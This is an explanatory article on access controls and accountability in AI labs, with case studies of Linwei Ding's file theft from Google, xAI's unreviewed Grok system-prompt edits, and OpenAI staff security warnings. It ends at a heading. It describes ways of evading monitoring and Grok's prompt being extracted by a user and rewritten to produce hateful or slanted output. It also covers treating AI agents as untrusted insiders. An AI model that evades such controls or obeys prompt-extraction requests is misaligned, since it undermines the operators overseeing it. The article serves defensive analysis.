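# Internal access controls and accountability in AI research labs

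## What a lab protects, and how access rules work

Internal access controls are the rules and mechanisms that determine who inside an organisation may enter a place, read a file, or use or change a system. At an AI lab, meaning a company that develops advanced AI models, they determine which employees can copy a model, alter its behaviour or attend the meeting where its successor is planned. Accountability means that an action can be traced to a named person, and that this person and their managers have a duty to answer for it. A lab can have one without the other. For example, it might lock a room but keep no record of who enters, or keep complete records but make nobody responsible for reviewing them.

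Access controls and accountability both exist to contain insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access causes harm with it, deliberately or by mistake. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a handbook by Google engineers, asks readers to work out what damage they could do to their employer deliberately, and then the worst they could do by accident. A mistyped command runs with the same permissions as a malicious one, so the same limits help against both.

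### What there is to guard

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND, a US research organisation, called them an AI company's "crown jewels" in 2024 because a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. The lab's own safeguards offer little protection after a theft. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that further training can often remove them. Labs also need to control who uses unreleased models. They use models inside the company (internal deployment), often before any public release, and until that release insiders are almost the only people who could misuse them.

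Code and training methods are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A weight file can be kept on one guarded server, but a method is spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on it. It may also be short enough to reveal in a phone call. Participants in RAND's workshop thought this was true even of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Someone who steals a method still needs chips, data and engineers to exploit it, whereas someone who steals a weight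 file can run the model without doing any research.

Plans that people discuss in meetings leak the same way, and no file permission covers a conversation.

A lab also needs to protect the instructions it places ahead of every conversation to steer what a deployed model does and how it talks. The main danger is that an employee who can edit these instructions unchecked can change what every user sees, without copying anything. Having a colleague review changes before they go live is the usual remedy and an effective one, and engineers at Google recommend it for configuration changes. Training data and customer data need protection too, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists both as critical assets alongside weights.

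### Who counts as an insider

Employees are the most obvious insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class them with cybercrime syndicates as adversaries because defending against either takes a comparable investment. An insider has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but starts with access. Contractors can have that access too, as can outside evaluators if a lab lets them test a model before release. Business partners may hold the assets themselves. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside the company only with Microsoft, and that other parties used its most capable models through an interface.

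Software agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks, often with an employee's credentials, now belong on the list as well. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models an unnamed lab where coding agents can access some internal systems and the deployed model's access can grow over time. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, with limits and monitoring to match. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may show an employee material that the employee has no permission to open. And if an agent works under a staff login, the log records its actions under that person's name, which is a problem for accountability even when nothing goes wrong.

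### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to run an experiment on the weights of an unreleased model.

The system first checks who the user is. Shah and colleagues call for verifying every identity with a second factor, such as a security key (a small physical device the user must have on hand). Barrett and colleagues add a check on the user's computer. In their scheme, plugging into the network in a company conference room gives no more access than connecting from a café.

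The next check is permission, or whether her job includes this resource. The governing principle is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access the job needs, for only as long as it needs it. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply this principle to model weights. They note that collecting data and training a large model takes many teams, so many people end up with access, though they don't say how many. Their first line of defence is to reduce that access to those who need it, "for only the time that they need it". They apply the rule to buildings and computing clusters as well as software. They also describe a dedicated team that continuously supervises who has access to what and how each person uses it, looking for odd behaviour and for permissions to trim. The paper, which they call exploratory, is the company's account of its own approach.

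Least privilege limits what a thief, a careless employee or someone with a stolen password can reach. It also creates administrative work, because somebody has to define narrow roles, and researchers who keep being refused access will ask for broad ones. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, from the GPT-4 period, describes an internal tool called AccessManager meant to counter this. A user searches for a resource, and a language model suggests a specific role that would grant access to it. A human checks the suggestion, since the model may propose the wrong role. Barrett and colleagues would concentrate the effort on more sensitive material. In their scheme, anyone in the company may read public material, groups with a business purpose may read sensitive material, and nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive material.

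Permission also depends on which project a person works on. Under compartmentalisation, staff see information only about the projects they have been admitted to. This can range from an informal habit of telling only the relevant team to cryptographic barriers between groups, and it keeps one disloyal or careless person from leaking everything. The twenty experts who advised the RAND study strongly agreed that protecting methods depends on compartmentalisation. But it hinders AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several projects. It also makes accountability harder, because when fewer people can see a project, fewer can notice that something in it is wrong.

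A request for something as sensitive as unreleased weights then goes to another person for approval. This is two-party authorisation, a rule that a sensitive action needs the approval or presence of a second qualified person. It stops someone acting alone and catches honest errors. It does little against two people who collude or an approver who accepts requests out of habit, and it delays work when the approver is unavailable. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, several people at OpenAI must approve a grant of access to unreleased weights. A rule like this still lets a researcher work alone once she has access. Requiring a second person each time she opens the files is much stricter, but also much more inconvenient.

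A related rule, separation of duties, divides a task so that nobody can both carry it out and approve it. NIST, the US standards institute, includes it in its requirements for organisations that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. NIST did not write these requirements for AI labs, but the same reasoning applies there. One of its examples is that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit. Otherwise an administrator could grant himself access and then delete the record of it. Separating duties requires extra staff and handovers, which is hardest on small teams that work quickly.

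Once the researcher has access, the system records what she does in an audit log, a record of who did what and when that those people cannot alter. Barrett and colleagues want the log to also include the reason for each action, by tying the action to a ticket or case number that software can check automatically.

Somebody should then review both the log and the permission. NIST requires organisations to review regularly whether each role still needs its privileges, but lets them decide how often.

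The last step is withdrawing access. A draft of a larger NIST control catalogue calls for telling account managers when a user leaves, changes jobs or no longer needs to know the information. This step is easy to neglect because people rarely complain about having too much access. The experts in the RAND study judged that even the weakest class of adversary, an amateur with a few days and at most $1,000, could exploit the risk from former employees.

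### Preventing and detecting

Some of these steps are preventive controls, which stop an action, and others are detective controls, which only reveal it afterwards. NIST combines both in one requirement, under which organizations must prevent ordinary users from running privileged functions, such as changing system settings, and log when privileged users run them. The logging is there because some people can't do their jobs without access that would also let them do damage.

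Preventive controls protect model weights fairly well. The lab in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* caps outgoing data from employees' devices, which slows the copying of weights because the files are very large. It also requires several people for access to its most sensitive assets. The lab is designed to resist only unsophisticated insiders, and a data cap doesn't stop anyone from leaking a training method that fits in a paragraph.

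A detective control works only if a person or a program examines the record and someone acts on the result. An unread log may help an investigator reconstruct events months later, but until then it detects nothing. If nobody reads the log, the detection lag (the time between an event and the responsible organisation learning of it) depends on chance.

Barrett and colleagues argue that whoever reviews an access log must know what an action does and why a colleague might need it, so at Google they usually leave the review of emergency access to the team concerned. Teammates can spot someone who keeps using emergency powers to open a resource he doesn't need, but they may also be his friends. Google therefore gives the search for security breaches to a central group, which can connect small anomalies across teams. The engineers warn that audits become "rubber stamps" without a culture that takes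 reviews seriously.

Logs can also record too little detail. If an engineer opens an interactive session with a powerful administrative tool, an entry showing that the session began reveals almost nothing about what the engineer did in it, and Barrett and colleagues consider many methods of recording such sessions trivial for a knowledgeable insider to bypass. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes controls that can provide other evidence, such as watching accounts for atypical use and matching audit records with physical monitoring. The matching could expose a login made inside a building when the account's owner never entered it.

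### Nights, weekends and home offices

Much everyday oversight is informal. A colleague notices an unfamiliar screen or asks why a job is running on the wrong cluster. Most of this oversight is lost during out-of-hours work, which is work done at night, at weekends or on holidays, when fewer colleagues and reviewers are present. The term includes unattended automated runs. Remote work prevents colleagues from noticing things in passing at any hour. Formal controls that need a human response also weaken out of hours, because an alert at 2 a.m. on a Sunday does little until someone responds. This argument is based on how the controls work rather than on incident counts, but it seems sound.

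Access rules can depend on when and where a request is made. NIST lists time of day, day of the week and place of origin as possible conditions for access, and tells organisations to consider time zones and travel. It also requires separate authorisation for running privileged commands remotely. A lab can't stop all activity in the evening, though, because people leave long computing jobs running overnight. NIST's rule on ending sessions allows for this. Logging a user out stops the processes tied to the session, except those the user created to continue afterwards, so an agent or a training job can keep acting with a user's authority after that user has logged out.

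Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stranger can more easily read a screen or take a device in homes, shared offices and conference venues. Their stricter measures confine remote work to approved fixed locations, and the strictest forbid it for the most sensitive methods. They also suggest compulsory holidays and rotation of duties. Irregularities tend to surface when the usual operator is away, and rotation prevents anyone from spending years unsupervised on the same system.

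### What managers and boards do not know

A knowledge gap is the difference between what staff know about a project and what managers or the board know. The first is between staff and their managers. An engineer may know that her team's second approver agrees to every request within seconds, while her manager sees a report that two people approved every request. The report is accurate, but only the engineer knows that the control has stopped working.

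The second gap is between managers and the board. Directors rely heavily on executives for information about the company, and those executives have reasons to present their own controls favourably. Compartmentalisation can widen both gaps if it keeps information from the people who are supposed to supervise.

Information can travel upward by other routes. OpenAI lists employee escalation as one way it learns of possible safety incidents, along with automated monitoring, user feedback, regulators and the press. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place reporting channels and whistleblower protection among the fairly basic security measures, next to training and exit procedures. This makes sense because staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to give warnings. For the board, the conventional remedy is an internal audit unit, which is independent of the managers it examines and reports to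 the board on whether controls work. Internal audit is the last of the "three lines of defence" in corporate risk management.

### Why research labs find this hard

Many AI researchers trained in universities, where people earn credit and find collaborators by sharing results early. Google researchers published the transformer openly in 2017. A security team can see the same openness as a vulnerability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that research teams often need broad access to training improvements so that people can try them and build on them. They also count conference talks and casual conversation among the main ways that methods leak.

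The experts in the RAND study argued most over measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Most people on both sides agreed that strong security was needed and that it had serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about which secrets justified those drawbacks. OpenAI reports that raising security standards in its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

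## Google and Linwei Ding: copied files and a borrowed badge

Google already had many of the controls described above when Linwei Ding, one of its engineers, spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal cloud account. Google had hired Ding, known to colleagues as Leon, in 2019 to work on software for its AI supercomputers. While working there, he took senior roles at two Chinese start-ups without telling Google, and he resigned in December 2023. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge overturned the espionage convictions that August. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing.

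Much of the chronology comes from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), and a guilty verdict doesn't prove every claim in it. Testimony and computer logs from the trial, which The Wire China covered at length, support the prosecutors' account of the copying and the badge.

### How the copying escaped notice

Ding's job was to make AI chips work together efficiently in Google's data centres, so Google had authorised him to read confidential documents about them. He copied material from those documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. The first upload, on 21 May 2022, contained 129 files, and within about two months he had uploaded nearly 600. Prosecutors dated the last upload in this series to 2 May 2023.

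Published figures for what Ding took range from 105 to 14,000 because they count different things. Prosecutors alleged more than 500 unique files in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and raised this to more than 1,000 a year later. By the trial, the total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of those documents contained trade secrets. The Wire China reports 2,425 pages of alleged trade secrets, which fits the "more than two thousand pages" in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), which covers the opening statements, gives 14,000 files, almost certainly a mistake for pages.

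Google did monitor transfers out of its network. Matt Linton, a member of its security team, testified that Ding's method removed the information the monitoring tool used to flag files, such as a document's author and the internal folder it came from. The volume of traffic also made the search harder. Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, so a filter that flagged only one in 10,000 would still produce 600 cases a day for analysts. The destination probably looked ordinary too, since Google's employees use the company's own cloud storage for work.

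The method probably mattered more than the timing. The first upload and the later one that Google noticed were both on Saturdays, but the last upload of the main series was on a Tuesday, and automatic logging also runs on weekends.

An employee can copy designs and methods by pasting text into a notes app, but not model weights. None of the charges against Ding involved weights; the trade secrets concerned Google's chips, the networking hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. The case is therefore strong evidence that an authorised employee could get documents past Google's monitoring, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how well Google guarded its models.

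### The badge in California

On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, an intern scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his Google building in California while he was in China looking for investors. He had given her the badge and asked her to scan it occasionally so that he would appear to be at work. Google's investigators discovered this at the end of the month, when they watched the entrance camera footage.

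A badge log records where a card was used, but the card's owner may have been elsewhere. According to the US Department of Justice, Google collected badge times, the internet addresses of employees' logins and the records of their second-factor checks in one database, which software and analysts examined for signs of trouble. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team.

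Google could also have compared Ding's badge and login records with his travel reports. It told employees to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited network access for those travelling to certain countries, including China. If Ding had reported the trip, the badge scans in California would have contradicted his report, and if he hadn't, a login from China would have revealed the undeclared travel. Either mismatch would have justified checking the camera footage, which showed who was using his badge.

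None of this worked in time. The Wire China reports that Google should have known from the laptop's internet address that Ding was in China, but failed to flag the conflict with his badge records. It does not say why. Ding also uploaded files from Google's network while in China, so either Google did not recognise where he was or its limits on access from China did not stop him uploading. An employee can disguise a connection's origin, for example by routing it through a computer in another country, but nothing in the trial coverage suggests that Ding needed to.

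The intern testified that after Google began requiring people to return to the office in 2023, it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for one another. When a company uses badge data to enforce attendance, even employees with no security violation to hide have a reason to falsify it. The security team then gets more false alarms and less reliable records for investigations. Badge-sharing can also put the blame on the wrong person. If the person carrying Ding's badge had done something harmful inside, the door log would have shown Ding's name.

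The earliest badge scan that prosecutors listed came seven months after Ding had finished the main series of uploads and only 25 days before Google uncovered them. A working alert could therefore have shortened the last stage of the affair but could not have prevented the copying. Google may have had a better opportunity to detect it during an earlier trip. Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, in the middle of the period when he was copying files, and met investors there for one of the start-ups. Prosecutors did not describe in the indictment what Google knew about that stay, or whether he was working remotely or on leave.

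### Three weeks in December

Google's monitoring eventually detected an upload. Around 2 December 2023, Ding moved more files (66, according to The Wire China) from his work computer to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected he might be changing jobs and planning to recruit colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video on 8 December, at 9am in California and 1am in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. That was one of the three days on which the intern scanned Ding's badge, so Google soon had a door record that contradicted Fuller's impression. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any confidential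 material, and Fuller closed the case.

This looks like the most avoidable failure. Searching Ding's history on 8 December would probably have revealed his earlier uploads, because Google already had logs of them and its staff found them that way three weeks later. Instead, the company accepted a written promise from Ding while he was under suspicion. According to the US Department of Justice, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the promise.

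Ding resigned on 26 December, giving 5 January as his last day. He kept his network access, and two days later he tried to open a large number of internal documents, some of which the system blocked. That night somebody outside the company, whose identity isn't public, told Google about a pitch he had given in Beijing. Google then searched his activity and, on or about 29 December, found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

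The detection lag was 587 days, or a little over 19 months, from the first upload to that discovery, and about eight months from the last upload in May 2023. Google had noticed the much smaller December upload within six days. An average of these delays would mean little, because Google's systems never detected the main series of uploads, and the company discovered it when it did because an outsider got in touch.

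Google suspended Ding's network access that night, within an hour of the tip, but did not lock his laptop. At 7.30 the next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Half an hour later he deleted thousands of PDFs from the laptop, and Google locked it about half an hour after that. The company's logs recorded the deletions.

### Jobs that Google did not know about

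Google's employment agreement barred staff from outside work that directly related to its business or conflicted with its interests. Google relied largely on employees to declare such work, and Ding declared none. Less than a month after Ding's first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, was emailing him about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips, which was close to what he did at Google.

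Ding openly presented Zhisuan in November 2023 at an investor event in Beijing run by MiraclePlus, a programme that funds and trains start-ups. He claimed on a slide that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms on that scale. The next day MiraclePlus published a profile that named him and described his work at Google. Google did not hear about this for more than a month. A periodic search of public sources for outside roles held by staff with sensitive access might have found the profile sooner, although Ding had done most of the copying by then. Such searches also intrude on employees' private lives, so they would be hard to justify for a whole workforce. More careful vetting at recruitment would probably have achieved little, since Ding had worked at Google for three years before the first upload.

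MiraclePlus missed a chance to expose him as well. It asked for professional references, and Ding named a Google vice president he had never met. Prosecutors said that he had created the email address he supplied, and that he downloaded voice-changing software the day before a scheduled reference call. It isn't clear whether the call took place. If MiraclePlus had contacted the vice president through Google, it would have exposed the deception and might have alerted Google months earlier.

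### Did Google protect the documents?

Ding's lawyers did not deny that he copied material or started a business in China. They argued that he had taken notes for his own use, and that breaking an employer's rules is not a crime. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone or even opened the files after uploading them. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. The prosecution's experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of the design work.

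The defence also attacked Google's security, because under US law information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. In closing arguments reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), the lawyers said many of the 105 documents were open to more than 160,000 Google employees. Some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information had appeared in patents. One of the lawyers mentioned in her opening statement a cartoon that Google had labelled confidential.

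This is hard to reconcile with the indictment, in which prosecutors stated that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose jobs related to them. The jury convicted on every category of secret after deliberating for less than three hours, so it must have considered Google's measures reasonable for at least some of the documents in each. But that legal standard is low, and a company can meet it while falling far short of least privilege. If the figure of 160,000 is even roughly right, Google was relying mainly on its staff's honesty and on catching leaks afterwards. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's handling of insider threat "horrific". He was judging from outside, but the closed investigation and the missed badge mismatch support his criticism.

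Ding doesn't seem to have been an especially skilled thief, but copying and pasting was enough to take the files. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Judge Vince Chhabria describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he was harsher at sentencing, where he called it a "systematic, brazen effort".

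### The espionage ruling and the sentence

Trade secret theft requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the government need not have sponsored the theft. The timing later troubled him. Google's logs established what Ding copied between May 2022 and April 2023 but could not establish what he meant to do with it, and the evidence of his plans to work with Chinese state bodies dated from the following autumn. At a hearing in June, covered in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutors argued that Ding could have had the plan from the start and that his download in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that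 the theft was already complete by then. In August he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts.

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge exceeded the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it understated the seriousness of the theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives as $2,500 and Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives as $25,000. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported that in October, while his appeal was pending, the United States sanctioned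 five Chinese entities tied to him. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* indicates that his own company was among them.

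## xAI and the unreviewed changes to Grok in 2025

In February 2025 and again in May, somebody changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, without the approval xAI expected. Users saw the results in public, so the changes came to light much faster than Linwei Ding's copying of Google's files, which didn't alter any of Google's products and took the company more than 19 months to discover. Almost everything known about how the changes to Grok happened comes from posts by xAI and one of its founders on X, the social network where Grok replies to users.

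### How a system prompt works

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a lab places ahead of every conversation. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a typical one, in which the lab tells the model that it is a chatbot, that it should be helpful and honest, and that it should not help anyone commit a crime. The model generates each reply from both the system prompt and the user's message. If the two conflict, the system prompt normally takes precedence.

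All conversations in a product start from the same stored text, so one edit reaches every user at once. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) note in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that such an edit takes effect instantly, unlike retraining a model or deploying new code.

In 2024, Anthropic used a much slower method to make a demonstration version of its chatbot Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Anthropic's researchers first had to find the parts of the model that represented the bridge and then amplify them. Editing a prompt requires no such research, but the results can be clumsy because the model receives an instruction about one subject even in conversations about others.

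### February 2025

About a week after Grok 3 was released, an X user asked it who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print its instructions. According to eWeek, one instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a report that the line also appeared in the reasoning Grok can display with an answer.

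Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder and its head of engineering, confirmed that the line was real. He said an employee had seen negative posts on X, thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved. The coverage does not give the time of the edit, so how long it went undetected is unknown. If the employee made it after Grok 3's release, it went undetected for about a week at most.

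Babuschkin did not name the employee, but volunteered that the person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that "the system is working as it should". This was a reasonable point, because xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could inspect them, and a user did inspect them. But that check depended on someone outside the company. An employee had instructed Grok to ignore criticism of xAI's owner, and no colleague stopped the change before it reached users.

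eWeek adds that, by Babuschkin's account, code reviewers missed the change. This is hard to square with his complaint that the employee hadn't asked anyone. Perhaps the edit went through a formal review in which nobody read it carefully, or perhaps reviewers only had a chance to see it once it was live. The two failures need different remedies, and Babuschkin's published remarks don't settle which one occurred.

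### May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok's reply bot on X began inserting the widely disputed claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Users noticed the pattern and posted screenshots. The behaviour lasted "a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), and many of the replies were then deleted.

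xAI stayed silent until late on Thursday. It then announced that at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this person had "circumvented" its existing code review process for prompt changes. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI explained neither how anyone had been able to do this nor why the change initially went unnoticed. xAI also gave no time for the correction, so "a few hours" is the best available estimate of how long the edited prompt was in use. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok later questioned the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible. If it was, the effects outlasted those few hours.

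The company disclosed less about the person responsible than it had in February. It did not give the person's name, job or motive, or say what happened to them afterwards. Several outlets used the phrase "rogue employee", which appears in a reply that Grok generated for a user. VentureBeat reproduces that reply alongside xAI's plainer statement. Grok's output is poor evidence of what happened inside xAI, since a chatbot can produce a plausible but false story about its own instructions. xAI called the modification unauthorised, but did not say that the person lacked permission to edit prompts. The person may have had that permission and still broken the rule about approval.

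The early hour of the edit, 3:15 AM, probably wasn't very important. xAI did not say where the person was working, so it may not have been night for them. Software that blocks unapproved edits also works equally well at any hour. But a bad edit made at night may stay live longer if nobody is on duty to restore the old prompt.

### The three promised remedies

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to let the public comment on every change. It also promised additional checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

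The additional checks address the failure in May most directly, but only if software enforces them. If code review is only customary, anyone with permission to edit the prompt can put a new version live without a colleague's approval. Under enforced review, the live system accepts prompts only from a protected store, which rejects any change until a second person has approved it. Administrators must follow the same process, except for an emergency procedure that alerts other people as soon as someone uses it. Enforced review takes more time, since an engineer making an urgent fix at night would have to wake a reviewer, and xAI often needs to change prompts quickly. In February, it had to patch Grok within days of release after the bot said that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty.

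The monitoring team addresses a separate problem, slow response. xAI said the team would deal with Grok's answers, so it would see an unapproved edit only after the edit had affected the public. xAI could get an earlier warning by alerting the person on duty whenever the live prompt changed and showing whether a colleague had approved the new text. This is much easier than picking out Ding's uploads from Google's daily traffic, because companies change system prompts far less often than their staff move files. The person on duty would also need the authority to restore the old version without waiting for a manager.

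Publishing system prompts lets outsiders look for changes that staff have missed or don't want to report. It cannot prevent an edit, and it is only useful if the published prompt matches the live one. It matters most for subtle changes. Users noticed the May edit because the answers were absurdly off topic, but they could miss a slight political slant in relevant answers for months. Neumann and colleagues cite the protection of proprietary methods and the risk that users will learn how to get round safety rules as reasons for secrecy.

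xAI did start publishing. xAI's GitHub page lists a public collection of prompts for both its chat assistant and its bot on X. But the collection seems to have been a copy that staff updated separately from the live system. Within days of its opening, commenters in a forum thread by pavel_lishin, *The Utter Flimsiness of XAI's Processes*, were discussing an outsider's edit that an employee had apparently accepted into the public version. xAI reversed it, seemingly before it affected Grok. The thread is weak evidence, but if its account is correct, somebody approved a change carelessly just after the company had promised stricter review.

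### July 2025

The remedies faced a serious test less than two months later. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to its public instructions telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, an update to code that fed into the X bot restored an old set of instructions. Grok then posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

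xAI blamed the code update and did not call it unauthorised. Neumann and colleagues, in their introduction, attribute an explanation about "unauthorized changes" to the July incident, but that was the company's account of May. July is therefore no proof that someone evaded the new checks. A reviewer may have approved the update without realising that it would revive old instructions. Review of the prompt file alone would miss this, because the text that reaches the model also depends on the code that assembles it. Reviewers would need to see the complete assembled text before and after a change.

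Review also does not protect users from changes that a company's leaders want. xAI added the line about political incorrectness to Grok's public instructions, and there is no sign that an employee did so against the company's wishes.

The round-the-clock team, if it existed by then, performed badly. It took at most 16 hours to respond, since the hateful posts may have begun some time after the update. But the bot still appears to have stayed online longer than the May edit lasted, although xAI had promised faster responses. Either the people on duty missed posts that users were sharing widely, or they could not get the bot switched off. xAI's published explanation covers the code but doesn't mention the team.

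Publishing Grok's system prompt let outsiders see only some of the changes. They could read the line added over the holiday weekend and follow the repairs. xAI deleted that line on 9 July, added a similar permission on 12 July, and on 15 July told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. However, Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that text xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts did not appear in the published history. He called the manual publishing process inadequate and urged xAI to update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

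That advice still looks right. About a year after xAI created the collection, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party tracking page, listed its latest change as six months old. The tracker rounds its dates, but xAI released new versions of Grok during any six-month period consistent with them. In July 2026 the company published the code and prompts of its coding agent, Grok Build. Willison (2026) noted that the company published them in a single release with no history of earlier changes, and that one prompt included an instruction not to reveal the prompt's contents.

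Two later Grok scandals are weaker tests of the remedies because no public evidence shows that an unapproved edit caused either. In November 2025, Grok began flattering Musk in answers to unrelated questions, which he blamed on manipulative prompts from users. In December, users reported that it would alter photographs of real people, including minors, to show them in underwear or bikinis. In both cases, though, users again raised the alarm.

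### A rogue employee or an unenforced rule

There are two plausible explanations for the unapproved May edit. An employee may have defeated a working safeguard, or someone may have ignored a review rule that no software enforced.

xAI's word "circumvented" suggests a real barrier, but it can also mean that someone skipped a step. The company's promise to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review" supports the second reading, since in May at least one person evidently could. The same problem had occurred less than three months earlier, in February, and that incident also suggests that review was a custom and not technically enforced. Babuschkin wished the employee had talked to him or asked for confirmation first, and he described no safeguard that the employee had broken.

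An unenforced rule therefore fits the public evidence better, though an administrator could have misused emergency powers to bypass a control that bound everyone else. The February edit may also have been a third kind of failure, in which reviewers saw the change and let it through. In that case a technical block would not have helped, and xAI needed reviewers to read changes carefully before approving them.

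xAI could settle much of this without naming anyone. The permission settings from the day before the May edit would show which accounts could change the live prompt, and whether software required a second approval. An audit log would show how the edit went live and whether its author used an emergency override. The record of earlier prompt changes would probably be the most revealing. If many of them had gone live without a recorded approval, review was only a custom and the May edit was unusual mainly for its content. If every earlier change had an approval and only this one bypassed the system, the rogue employee becomes much more likely. Even then xAI would have to explain why one person was able to bypass it.

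## OpenAI's staff warnings about security, 2022 to 2026

Outsiders alerted Google to most of Ding's copying, and users of X exposed the changes to Grok. At OpenAI, some employees told management for years that internal controls were weak, so the main question is how managers responded. Most of the evidence comes from New York Times stories published in July 2024 and September 2026 and a Reuters story published in November 2026. Both outlets relied heavily on unnamed sources. OpenAI disputes some of what those sources say but has confirmed several of the underlying facts.

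### Before ChatGPT

The earliest warnings date from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Five unnamed people told Reuters, whose story NDTV carried, that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and its board. The staff thought that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

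Reuters quoted no document from that period, and after something has gone wrong, people may remember a four-year-old warning as clearer than it was. But five sources is a fair number, and OpenAI's reply did not include a denial. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in defending itself, including against insiders.

### The 2023 intrusion

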